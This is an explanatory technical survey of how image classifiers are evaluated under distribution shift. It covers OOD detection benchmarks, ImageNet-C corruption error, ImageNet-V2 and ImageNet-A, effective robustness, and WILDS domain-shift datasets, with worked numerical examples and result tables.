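To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues chose 64 classes from several sources, 35 of them from Species, and inspected every image themselves. To help them remember the 1,000 known classes, the screen showed the five that a transformer rated most likely for each image. They removed doubtful cases and any image in which a known object was even partly visible. They also interpreted class names broadly. ImageNet's orangutan class carries the scientific name of the Bornean species, but they also excluded Sumatran orangutans because the everyday word "orangutan" covers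 both. They kept northern elephant seals because these don't belong to ImageNet's sea lion class.

The opposite mistake is to train on a class and then test it as if it were new. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026), an audit by an independent researcher, reports this mistake in a test on scanned documents. The test counted memos as OOD, although the data used to train the network and fit the detector included memos. The AUROC was 32.6% because the detector correctly scored memos as familiar. It rose to 91.1% after Balachandran removed memos from training and retrained the network.

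### Differences in image source

A test set with no objects from ImageNet's classes can still differ from ImageNet in other ways. NINCO's images come from nature-observation websites, food datasets and photo-sharing sites, while ImageNet's come from search engines, so a detector could separate them partly by framing, lighting or image processing. Yang and colleagues tested detection scores on untrained networks with random weights and found that the scores were still highly sensitive to changes in image style.

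They built ImageNet-OOD to avoid both faults. They took all the images from ImageNet-21K, whose creators collected them in the same way as the standard ImageNet images, and then narrowed down the classes in several steps:

1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every class above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go, for example, because ice cream is a known class.
2. They removed every kind of organism, because WordNet's links between living things are unreliable. Its class "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but has no link to the cattle class.
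3. They widened each known class to a broader category, as in the example of the cat and the dog-vehicle classifier, and removed whatever fell inside.
4. They spent 20 hours looking at random samples of 50 images and at neighbouring WordNet classes, and kept 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones. "Aqualung" failed this test because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a known class.
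5. They spent another six hours removing images that looked mislabelled.

The resulting set has 31,807 images. Because of the second step, ImageNet-OOD contains no new animals or plants, although many of the 1,000 known classes are animals. It therefore can't be used to test whether a detector would flag an unfamiliar breed of dog. Yang and colleagues tried nine detection scores with 13 network architectures on this set, and the newer scores improved very little on MSP.

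Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, argue that even ImageNet-OOD may differ from the standard validation images in ways that a detector can exploit, so they looked for new classes inside the validation set itself. An earlier relabelling project had failed to match 2,597 of the 50,000 images to any known class. Annotators examined each one using reverse image search and descriptions from an AI model, and agreed that 655 clearly show something outside the known classes. One shows a fish called a Denison barb, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

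Rozumnyi and colleagues then ran 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer, and reported the best result for each OOD set. The table lists their results beside the contamination shares from Bitterwolf and colleagues.

| OOD set | Images with known objects | Best AUROC | Best FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 99.8% | 1.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 94.1% | 21.2% |
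| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 92.7% | 33.1% |
| NINCO | Removed by hand | 96.7% | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD | Removed by hand | 96.2% | 18.8% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | Removed by hand | 84.2% | 65.0% |

In the top four rows, FPR95 rises with the share of contaminated images. NINCO, a near-OOD set, gives better results than Textures, a far-OOD one. Contamination probably explains part of the difference, though the sets differ in other ways. The AUROC on SSB-hard is well above the 79.2% calculated earlier, so many of its contaminated images must score lower than ordinary ImageNet images. The known objects in those images may be small or in the background.

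These figures are optimistic for two reasons. They use the best of 21 detectors for each set, which nobody could pick without first seeing the test results. EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K labels before its final training on the 1,000 classes. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD take their classes from ImageNet-21K, so the network had probably already learned many of them.

The result for Fi-ImageNet-1k is hard to interpret for the opposite reason. Human checkers had mistaken every image in it for an example of a known class. More than half show a close relative of the original label, such as a different breed. The high FPR95 therefore reflects the difficulty of the classes as well as the shared source of the known and unknown images.

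Detectors that learn from OOD examples can directly exploit differences in source. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) fitted a linear detector to the features of 11 ImageNet networks. The average AUROC was 98.91% when they fitted it on half of an OOD set and tested it on the other half, but 91.65% when they fitted it on the other OOD sets and tested it on an unseen set. A score that used no OOD images reached 89.13%, so about three quarters of the apparent gain came from recognising the particular dataset. In the same comparison on CIFAR-100, the fitted detector fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the unfitted score's 80.84%. Choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's validation set, a common practice, did not inflate the results.

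### The "wrong questions" argument

In the position paper *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that a classifier trained only on known classes has no reason to learn what sets those classes apart from everything else, a problem that better test sets would not fix. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane a cat if the airplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

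A feature distance measures how unusual the network's representation of an image is, but an image of a new class can have a familiar representation. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The dog features overlapped heavily with the cat features, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

Logit scores measure how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose. A photograph containing several known objects can make it uncertain even though nothing in the picture is new. When Li and colleagues compared only such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 60%. Logit scores may also miss images from unknown classes, since none did much better than chance at flagging the "striped" images from Textures. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that these images often show zebras, which a detector should accept, so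 this result is weaker evidence than it appears.

Adding a "none of these" class works only for new classes similar to the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "none of these" examples. It handled bottles and cans well, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Modelling how common each image is in the training data doesn't solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image $x$ is new depends on a ratio:

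$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{new})}{p(x \mid \text{known})}$$

A model of the training data gives only the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which is how probable an input is among known inputs. Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers in place of images. Known inputs follow a bell curve centred at 0, new ones follow a curve centred at 2, and both have a variance of 1. A perfect model of the known inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is far more likely to be new. Its AUROC is about 86%. Treating larger numbers as more likely to be new gives 92%, but choosing that rule requires knowing that the new inputs lie above the known ones.

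To measure how much of the failure is unavoidable, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and new images. Even with DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points short of perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers on those features, and a more flexible classifier might do better. Ordinary detectors scored lower still, largely because they had no way to single out the features that mattered. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one OOD set made results worse on others.

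Lee and Kang's experiment suggests that the oracle sets an unrealistic standard. It is trained on the same OOD set it is tested on, so part of its advantage may come from recognising the dataset. Ordinary detectors may therefore be closer than they appear to the best achievable result on unfamiliar sources.

Detectors do often work. An AUROC of 95.74% on far-OOD sets, or an FPR95 of 1.2% on iNaturalist, would be hard to explain if the scores had nothing to do with new classes. Li and colleagues accept that these methods sometimes give reasonable benchmark results and that pre-training on many classes generally helps, but they claim that the scores measure something that only partly coincides with novelty. If so, a good result on iNaturalist's plants is real but doesn't carry over to new classes that share features with the known ones. An engineer who expects a particular kind of unknown object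 needs to test the detector on that kind.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found that models that match images to text detect unknown classes much better when given the correct names of those classes. These models have seen far more than the 1,000 known classes, so a tester can give them extra class names and flag any image that matches one of those names better than any known class. When a language model generated the names of similar-looking classes, the best FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k was about 51%. With the 522 correct names, which no engineer would have in advance, it was 6.0%.

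## Corrupted and newly collected images of known classes

When the test images show only known classes, researchers can measure accuracy directly. They either digitally alter existing images or collect new photographs of the same classes.

### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

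- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (which appears in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (from bit errors)
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic transformation (small regions stretched or squeezed), pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types in ImageNet-C has five levels of severity, which gives 75 versions of 50,000 images, or 3.75 million test images. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with corruptions that were absent from its training data. They supply four other corruptions, such as speckle noise and spatter, for tuning.

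Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for example, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To adjust for this, the benchmark divides a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the top-1 error under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

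The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100%. Suppose there were only two corruptions, with these invented error rates:

| Top-1 error (%) at severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, new network | 44 | 56 | 72 | 86 | 94 | 352 |
| Gaussian noise, AlexNet | 72 | 82 | 92 | 96 | 98 | 440 |
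| Brightness, new network | 26 | 27 | 29 | 32 | 36 | 150 |
| Brightness, AlexNet | 48 | 52 | 58 | 66 | 76 | 300 |

The corruption errors are 352/440 = 80% and 150/300 = 50%, so the mCE is 65%. The network's average error over the ten tests is 50.2%, so the mCE is not the percentage of images it gets wrong.

A network can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also define a relative corruption error, which counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

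$$\text{Relative CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} (E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}})}$$

If the clean errors in the example are 24% for the new network and 44% for AlexNet, the relative corruption error for noise is (352 − 120)/(440 − 220), or 105%. The new network makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet at every severity, but the noise reduces its accuracy slightly more.

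The original scores from 2019 show the same pattern for ResNet-50:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. However, the relative measure puts accurate networks at a disadvantage because they have more accuracy to lose. AlexNet can lose at most 56.5 percentage points, while ResNet-50 can lose 76.1. DenseNet-121 is clearer evidence that a less accurate network can be more robust, because it makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean images but has a lower mCE.

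### Why severity matters

The mCE adds the five severities together, which hides where a network starts to fail. In *CNS-Bench* (Continuous Nuisance Shift Benchmark), Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) report accuracy at each severity separately. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. For each class and each shift, such as "ostrich" and "heavy snow", they trained a small set of extra weights that pushes the picture towards that shift. These weights are multiplied by a number called the scale, and a larger scale makes the shift stronger. They left the extra weights off for the first quarter of the generation steps, so the object mostly keeps its shape.

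The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes, with 32,028 images at each of six scales. One of its tables lists the accuracy of every tested classifier, including ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and a CLIP model with a large vision transformer (ViT-L/14):

| Scale of the shift | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
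| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

ConvNeXt-L leads until the last scale, where CLIP overtakes it. ConvNeXt-L still has the better average, so the average alone does not show this reversal. The two summary measures from ImageNet-C also rank the models differently. ConvNeXt-L has the lower corruption error (0.354 against 0.445), but CLIP has a much lower relative corruption error (0.228 against 0.672).

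Each accuracy in the table is an average over 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo) and six are weather conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). The table therefore doesn't show whether CLIP overtakes ConvNeXt-L in snow, in sketches or in both. The table also excludes the noise and blur from ImageNet-C, but Dünkel and colleagues found that rankings can also change with the severity of ImageNet-C's contrast corruption.

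The image filter may have helped CLIP. A strong shift can destroy the object, so the filter removed images that no longer seemed to show the right class. It used no ImageNet-trained networks, to avoid bias, but three of its four checks use CLIP features. Images that CLIP fails to recognise are therefore more likely to be removed from the test, especially at high scales, which could explain part of CLIP's lead at scale 2.5.

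Dünkel and colleagues also record a failure point for each image, which is the lowest scale at which the classifier gives a wrong answer:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}$$

Here $X(s)$ is the image at scale $s$, $c$ is its true class and $f$ is the classifier. Failures build up gradually as the scale rises under snow, but many classifiers fail abruptly around a scale of 1.5 under the cartoon style, possibly because they mistake the drawn-looking image for ImageNet's "comic book" class.

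### ImageNet-V2

Generated images and artificial corruptions may differ from what a camera meets in use. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, instead collected new photographs by repeating the process behind the ImageNet validation set as closely as they could:

1. They downloaded candidates from the photo-sharing site Flickr, using only pictures uploaded in about the same period as ImageNet's.
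2. They showed paid online workers grids of 48 candidates for a class and asked them to select the images that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each image. The share who selected an image is its selection frequency.
3. They hid original validation images in the grids to measure how often workers selected those.
4. For each class, they chose ten new images with selection frequencies similar to those of the originals, which gave 10,000 images in all.
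5. They checked the images by hand and removed any with a wrong label.

Every network tested did worse on the new set, ImageNet-V2. Top-1 accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points for most networks. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress in the ImageNet competition.

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts. Let $L_S$ be the error on the original test images and $L_D$ the error on the population those images came from. Let $L_{S'}$ and $L_{D'}$ be the same quantities for the new set.

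The adaptivity gap is $L_S - L_D$, the distribution gap is $L_D - L_{D'}$, and the sampling error is $L_{D'} - L_{S'}$. They sum to the total change, $L_S - L_{S'}$.

Sampling error is too small to explain the drop. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval is at most about one point either way.

The adaptivity gap arises when researchers keep choosing designs that do well on the same test images. Some of those designs may only suit those particular images. If this were the main cause, newer networks, which had more chances to benefit, should gain less on new images than on old ones. Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Across their networks, top-1 accuracy followed a straight line:

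$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \times \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

A gain of 10 points on the original images therefore goes with a gain of about 11 points on the new ones. This doesn't rule out adaptivity that lowers every network's accuracy on the new images by the same amount.

The distribution gap remained as the leading explanation. To test it, Recht and colleagues built two more sets from the same candidates, with higher selection frequencies:

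| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images at 0.7 or above | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets have correct labels, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that the matching had introduced a bias. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people would select an image. An image that 60% of people would select gets exactly seven votes out of ten about 21% of the time, compared with 27% for an image that 70% would select. If the pool contains many weak candidates, a set of images with seven votes each will include many that fewer than 70% of people would select, so the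 new images would be harder than one would expect from their votes. After the researchers measured the frequencies again and corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

About two thirds of the drop therefore comes from an imperfect match between the sets. The networks' mistakes still matter. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people were about as accurate on ImageNet-V2 as on the original images, so the new images seem to be harder for networks but not much harder for people.

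### ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A deliberately collects images that two ResNet-50 networks got wrong, whereas ImageNet-V2 aims to be a typical sample. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) gathered photographs of 200 ImageNet classes and discarded an image if either network classified any of ten crops correctly or gave the true class a probability above 15%. They also limited how often the same confusion could appear, then picked clear images by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the networks left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and 80 were included in the final set of 7,500 images.

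In early tests on ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 had a top-1 accuracy of 2.17%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. Ordinary classifiers get about 90% or more on normal photographs of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people get about 90% on ImageNet-A.

The selection makes these scores hard to interpret. Suppose two networks are each 90% accurate on 1,000 photographs, and a tester keeps only the 100 that the first network gets wrong. The first network now scores 0%. The second scores 90% if its mistakes are independent of the first's, and 0% if both make the same mistakes. The test therefore mainly measures how much the networks' mistakes overlap.

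ImageNet-A is still useful for showing that networks share weaknesses. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the images, had an accuracy of about 2%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks often relied on colour, texture or background, such as using snow to identify a shovel. But accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't estimate how often a network would fail on ordinary photographs, and it isn't a fair way to compare a ResNet-50 with another design.

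ImageNet-A is also of little use for comparing weaker networks. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower ImageNet accuracy than ResNet-50 nearly all scored close to the 0.5% expected by chance. Among networks more accurate than ResNet-50, each additional percentage point on ImageNet went with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on ImageNet-A therefore partly reflects networks no longer sharing the mistakes of ResNet-50, an older model.

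### The trend between ordinary and shifted accuracy

The linear trend seen on ImageNet-V2 also appears under other shifts. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, on ordinary and shifted images. On ImageNet-V2, a line fitted to 219 models explained 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy. For CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog, the figure was 99.0%. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line instead of off it.

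Existing theory did not predict this. It gives bounds of the form

$$|\text{acc}_D(f) - \text{acc}_{D'}(f)| \le d(D, D')$$

where $d$ is a distance between the two populations of images. If the distance is 0.3, a model with 80% ordinary accuracy could score anywhere from 50% to 100% on the shifted images. The bound allows a line but gives no reason to expect one.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model that does produce a line. Each image has a difficulty $\tau$, drawn from a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and each network has a skill $s$. The network classifies an image correctly with probability $\Phi(s - \tau)$, where $\Phi$ turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1 using the standard bell curve. Averaging over all images gives

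$$\text{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}\right)$$

Applying the inverse function $\Phi^{-1}$, known as the probit, leaves a straight-line function of skill. Two test sets with different difficulties give two such functions, so plotting one probit accuracy against the other gives a straight line. If only the average difficulty changes, every network loses the same amount on the probit scale. A loss of 0.35 comes close to the measured results:

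| Method | Original accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-V2 | Prediction with a loss of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

Recht and colleagues don't claim that this explanation is correct. It assumes that each image is equally difficult for every network, which need not be true of real images. ImageNet-A shows how far real images can depart from this assumption.

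### Effective robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy this well, a higher score on ImageNet-V2 may only mean that a network is better in general. Taori and colleagues define effective robustness as the gap between a network's shifted accuracy and the value the trend predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f))$$

The function $\beta$ is the trend fitted to standard networks, those trained on ImageNet without special measures to improve robustness. Suppose one network scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, while another scores 90% and 76%. The ImageNet-V2 line above gives predicted accuracies of 68.6% and 79.7% on the shifted images. The first network therefore has an effective robustness of +6.4 points and the second −3.7, even though the second is slightly more accurate on the shifted images.

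A network with positive effective robustness isn't necessarily useful. Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy when engineers add a robustness method to a network. The two measures can have opposite signs. Adversarial training, for example, teaches a network to resist small pixel changes designed to fool it. On a test that uses the worst frame from each short video clip, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But adversarial training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50s on those frames by 8.5 points on average, because it reduced their overall accuracy so much.

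Few methods moved networks above the line on ImageNet-V2. Training on much more data sometimes helped a little. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had −0.23. Among the non-standard networks, effective robustness to artificial image corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2.

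Training on images with altered artistic styles has the same problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that it lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.3%, but Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 points. Engineers therefore can't rely on ImageNet-C alone to judge whether a classifier will cope with new photographs.

### Where the trend breaks

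The trend does not hold on Camelyon17, a set of tissue image patches that models classify by whether they contain a tumour. The shifted images come from a hospital absent from training, with different staining and imaging methods. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new one. The variation remained after averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it but did not eliminate it. Effective robustness means little here because it measures a model's distance from a trend that this dataset doesn't show.

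In other cases, different groups of models follow different lines. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, models first trained on ImageNet follow a different line from models trained from scratch. A model's effective robustness then depends on which group is used as the baseline.

Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 also weakens the correlation. Miller and colleagues link this to how a shift changes the pattern of variation in the data. Noise adds equal variation in every direction, including those in which clean images hardly vary. Two models that are equally accurate on clean images can rely on those directions to different degrees, so the noise harms one more than the other.

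The correlation can even become negative. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features can be enough to cause this. For example, a model may use background details to memorise mislabelled pictures. Relying on those details might do little harm on familiar images but cause many mistakes when the backgrounds change. The model with the best accuracy on familiar images could then be a worse choice for the shifted ones.

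### Two meanings of effective robustness

Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. Ponnock (2026), in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, defines effective robustness as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}}$$

This ratio rises with ordinary accuracy, even for networks that stay on Recht and colleagues' trend line. On ImageNet-V2, it is 0.87 for PNASNet-large and 0.78 for AlexNet, which makes PNASNet-large look clearly more robust. But AlexNet is further above the line, by 1.5 points compared with 0.4 for PNASNet-large.

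Ponnock points out that the two definitions of robustness conflict, and his own results show that the choice between them can change a conclusion. He trained small vision transformers to copy which parts of an image a "teacher" network of the same size attends to, and tested them on several shifted sets, including ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2. Across 15 training runs, the ratio rose with the length of training (correlation 0.978), so longer training appeared to improve robustness. When he used the gap from a fitted trend instead, the relationship was negative, and longer training appeared to reduce robustness.

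## Known classes photographed or drawn in another domain

Domain shift, unlike blur or noise that a tester can add to any photograph, involves images that already belong to identifiable groups, called domains, such as all the tissue slides from one hospital or all the photographs from one camera. The tester holds out whole domains, so the training set contains no images from the test hospital or camera. A random split would not keep domains separate. Wildlife cameras, for example, take photographs in bursts, so a random split could put one frame in the training set and an almost identical one in the test set.

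Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets, describe training and test data as two mixtures of domains:

$$P_{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P_{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

Here $P_d$ is the distribution of images and labels in domain $d$, and $q_d$ is that domain's share of the data. In domain generalization, the training and test data have no domains in common. Koh and colleagues use the term "subpopulation shift" for the case where every test domain also appears in training, but the shares differ.

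### Drawings, toys and sketches

ImageNet's creators told annotators to collect photographs and leave out paintings and drawings. ImageNet-R (R for "renditions") instead contains 30,000 cartoons, sculptures, toys, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) gathered them for *The Many Faces of Robustness*, mostly from Flickr, with searches such as "lighthouse cartoon". Paid online workers selected the correct images, and graduate students then checked the selections. The team used only 200 classes partly because workers would have struggled to tell a drawn Norwich terrier from a drawn Norfolk terrier.

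The table gives top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment alters training images by passing them through a second network with distorted weights.

| Network | Photographs | ImageNet-R | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 points |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 points |
| ResNet-50, AugMix and DeepAugment | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 points |
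| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 points |

The adversarially trained network has the smallest difference but the lowest accuracy on both sets. Effective robustness can mislead in the same way.

More training data brought a much larger gain. A ResNeXt-101 network's accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 42.5% to 75.8% when it was pretrained on about a billion Instagram pictures. But Instagram has many artistic renditions, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a shift for that network. The same doubt applies to any model trained on pictures from the open web, including CLIP. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists such pretraining as one of two ways information about the test data can leak into a result. The other is choosing a model by its test scores.

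ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and removing wrong results by hand. Where fewer than 50 images remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes have fewer than 50 distinct sketches.

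AlexNet had 12.0% top-1 and 24.8% top-5 accuracy on the sketches, compared with about 56% top-1 accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. It labelled a sketch of an Afghan hound "swab (mop)" with a probability of 0.74, probably because the drawn fur looks like a mop head. Wang and colleagues then trained AlexNet to rely less on small local patterns, which raised its top-1 accuracy to 13.1%. This was a net gain, since the new network got 1,617 sketches right that the old one had missed but got 1,098 wrong that the old one had classified correctly.

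*Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports a larger gain from training AlexNet on images with randomly altered textures. Top-1 accuracy rose from 10.3% to 18.1%, and top-5 accuracy from 21.6% to 35.4%. An AlexNet trained on images in artistic styles scored 17.6% and 36.2%, so it was slightly worse on top-1 accuracy but slightly better on top-5.

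Some changes of domain do less damage than this. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 20 types of business from Google Street View storefront pictures, all taken in North America in 2019 with a new camera system. They then changed one thing at a time. The error was 27.2% on similar pictures, 28.6% with an older camera system, 27.7% for pictures from 2017 and 56.7% for pictures from France, where the buildings look different. AugMix, which had helped on ImageNet-R, lowered the error in France only to 55.4%.

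### A new hospital and new cameras

Two of the WILDS datasets are closer to real uses of a classifier. In Camelyon17, the network predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of a 96 by 96 pixel image of lymph node tissue contain any tumour. The images are patches taken from ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. In iWildCam, the network assigns one of 182 classes to a photograph from a camera trap, a fixed camera triggered by heat or motion. One class, "empty", accounts for about a third of the photographs.

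| Part of the dataset | Camelyon17 | iWildCam |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 302,436 patches, 3 hospitals | 129,809 photographs, 243 cameras |
| Validation, familiar domains | 33,560 patches, same 3 hospitals | 7,314 photographs, training cameras on other days |
| Validation, unseen domains | 34,904 patches, fourth hospital | 14,961 photographs, 32 cameras |
| Test, familiar domains | None | 8,154 photographs, training cameras on other days |
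| Test, unseen domains | 85,054 patches, fifth hospital | 42,791 photographs, 48 cameras |

In the 2021 version of their paper, Koh and colleagues report ten training runs of a DenseNet-121 on Camelyon17. Average accuracy was 93.2% on the training hospitals, 84.9% on the fourth hospital and 70.3% on the fifth, where chance is 50%. The runs differed only in their random starting conditions, yet accuracy on the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

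To check whether the fifth hospital's images were harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which means that much of the drop came from having no images from that hospital in the training set. Earlier research had identified staining as the main source of variation between hospitals.

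The 23-point gap between familiar and unseen hospitals is a poor estimate of the drop at a typical new hospital. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. The score on familiar hospitals is also too high, since the validation patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches. Neighbouring patches overlap, so a validation patch can share up to two thirds of its area with a training patch.

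### When the mix of classes changes too

A new camera changes the background and the lighting, but it also sees different animals. The results for a ResNet-50 on iWildCam depend heavily on which measure one reads:

| Photographs | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cameras (test) | 47.0% | 75.7% |
| Unseen cameras (validation) | 37.4% | 62.7% |
| Unseen cameras (test) | 31.0% | 71.6% |

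Accuracy fell by 4 points from familiar to unseen test cameras, but macro F1 fell by 16. Which group of unseen cameras is harder also depends on the measure. Koh and colleagues attribute this partly to the mix of classes, because a smaller share of the validation cameras' photographs were empty.

A smaller example shows how the mix alone can change accuracy. Suppose a classifier has two possible answers, "empty" and "ocelot". At every camera, it gets 90% of empty photographs and 60% of ocelots right. The old and new cameras each take 1,000 photographs:

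| | Old cameras | New cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Empty photographs | 800, of which 720 right | 300, of which 270 right |
| Ocelots | 200, of which 120 right | 700, of which 420 right |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 69% |

Accuracy falls by 15 points even though the classifier is no worse at recognising either class. A change in the mix of classes can also break the condition that P(y|x) stays the same, since a blurred spotted shape is more likely to be an ocelot where ocelots are common.

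Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, however rare it is. For each class $c$, the tester counts true positives (TP, images of the class labelled correctly), false positives (FP, other images given that label) and false negatives (FN, images of the class given another label):

$$F1_c = \frac{2\,\text{TP}_c}{2\,\text{TP}_c + \text{FP}_c + \text{FN}_c}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the per-class F1 scores. Koh and colleagues use it because rare species are often the most important to monitor. If a classifier labelled all of iWildCam "empty", its accuracy would be about 34%, but its macro F1 only about 0.3%.

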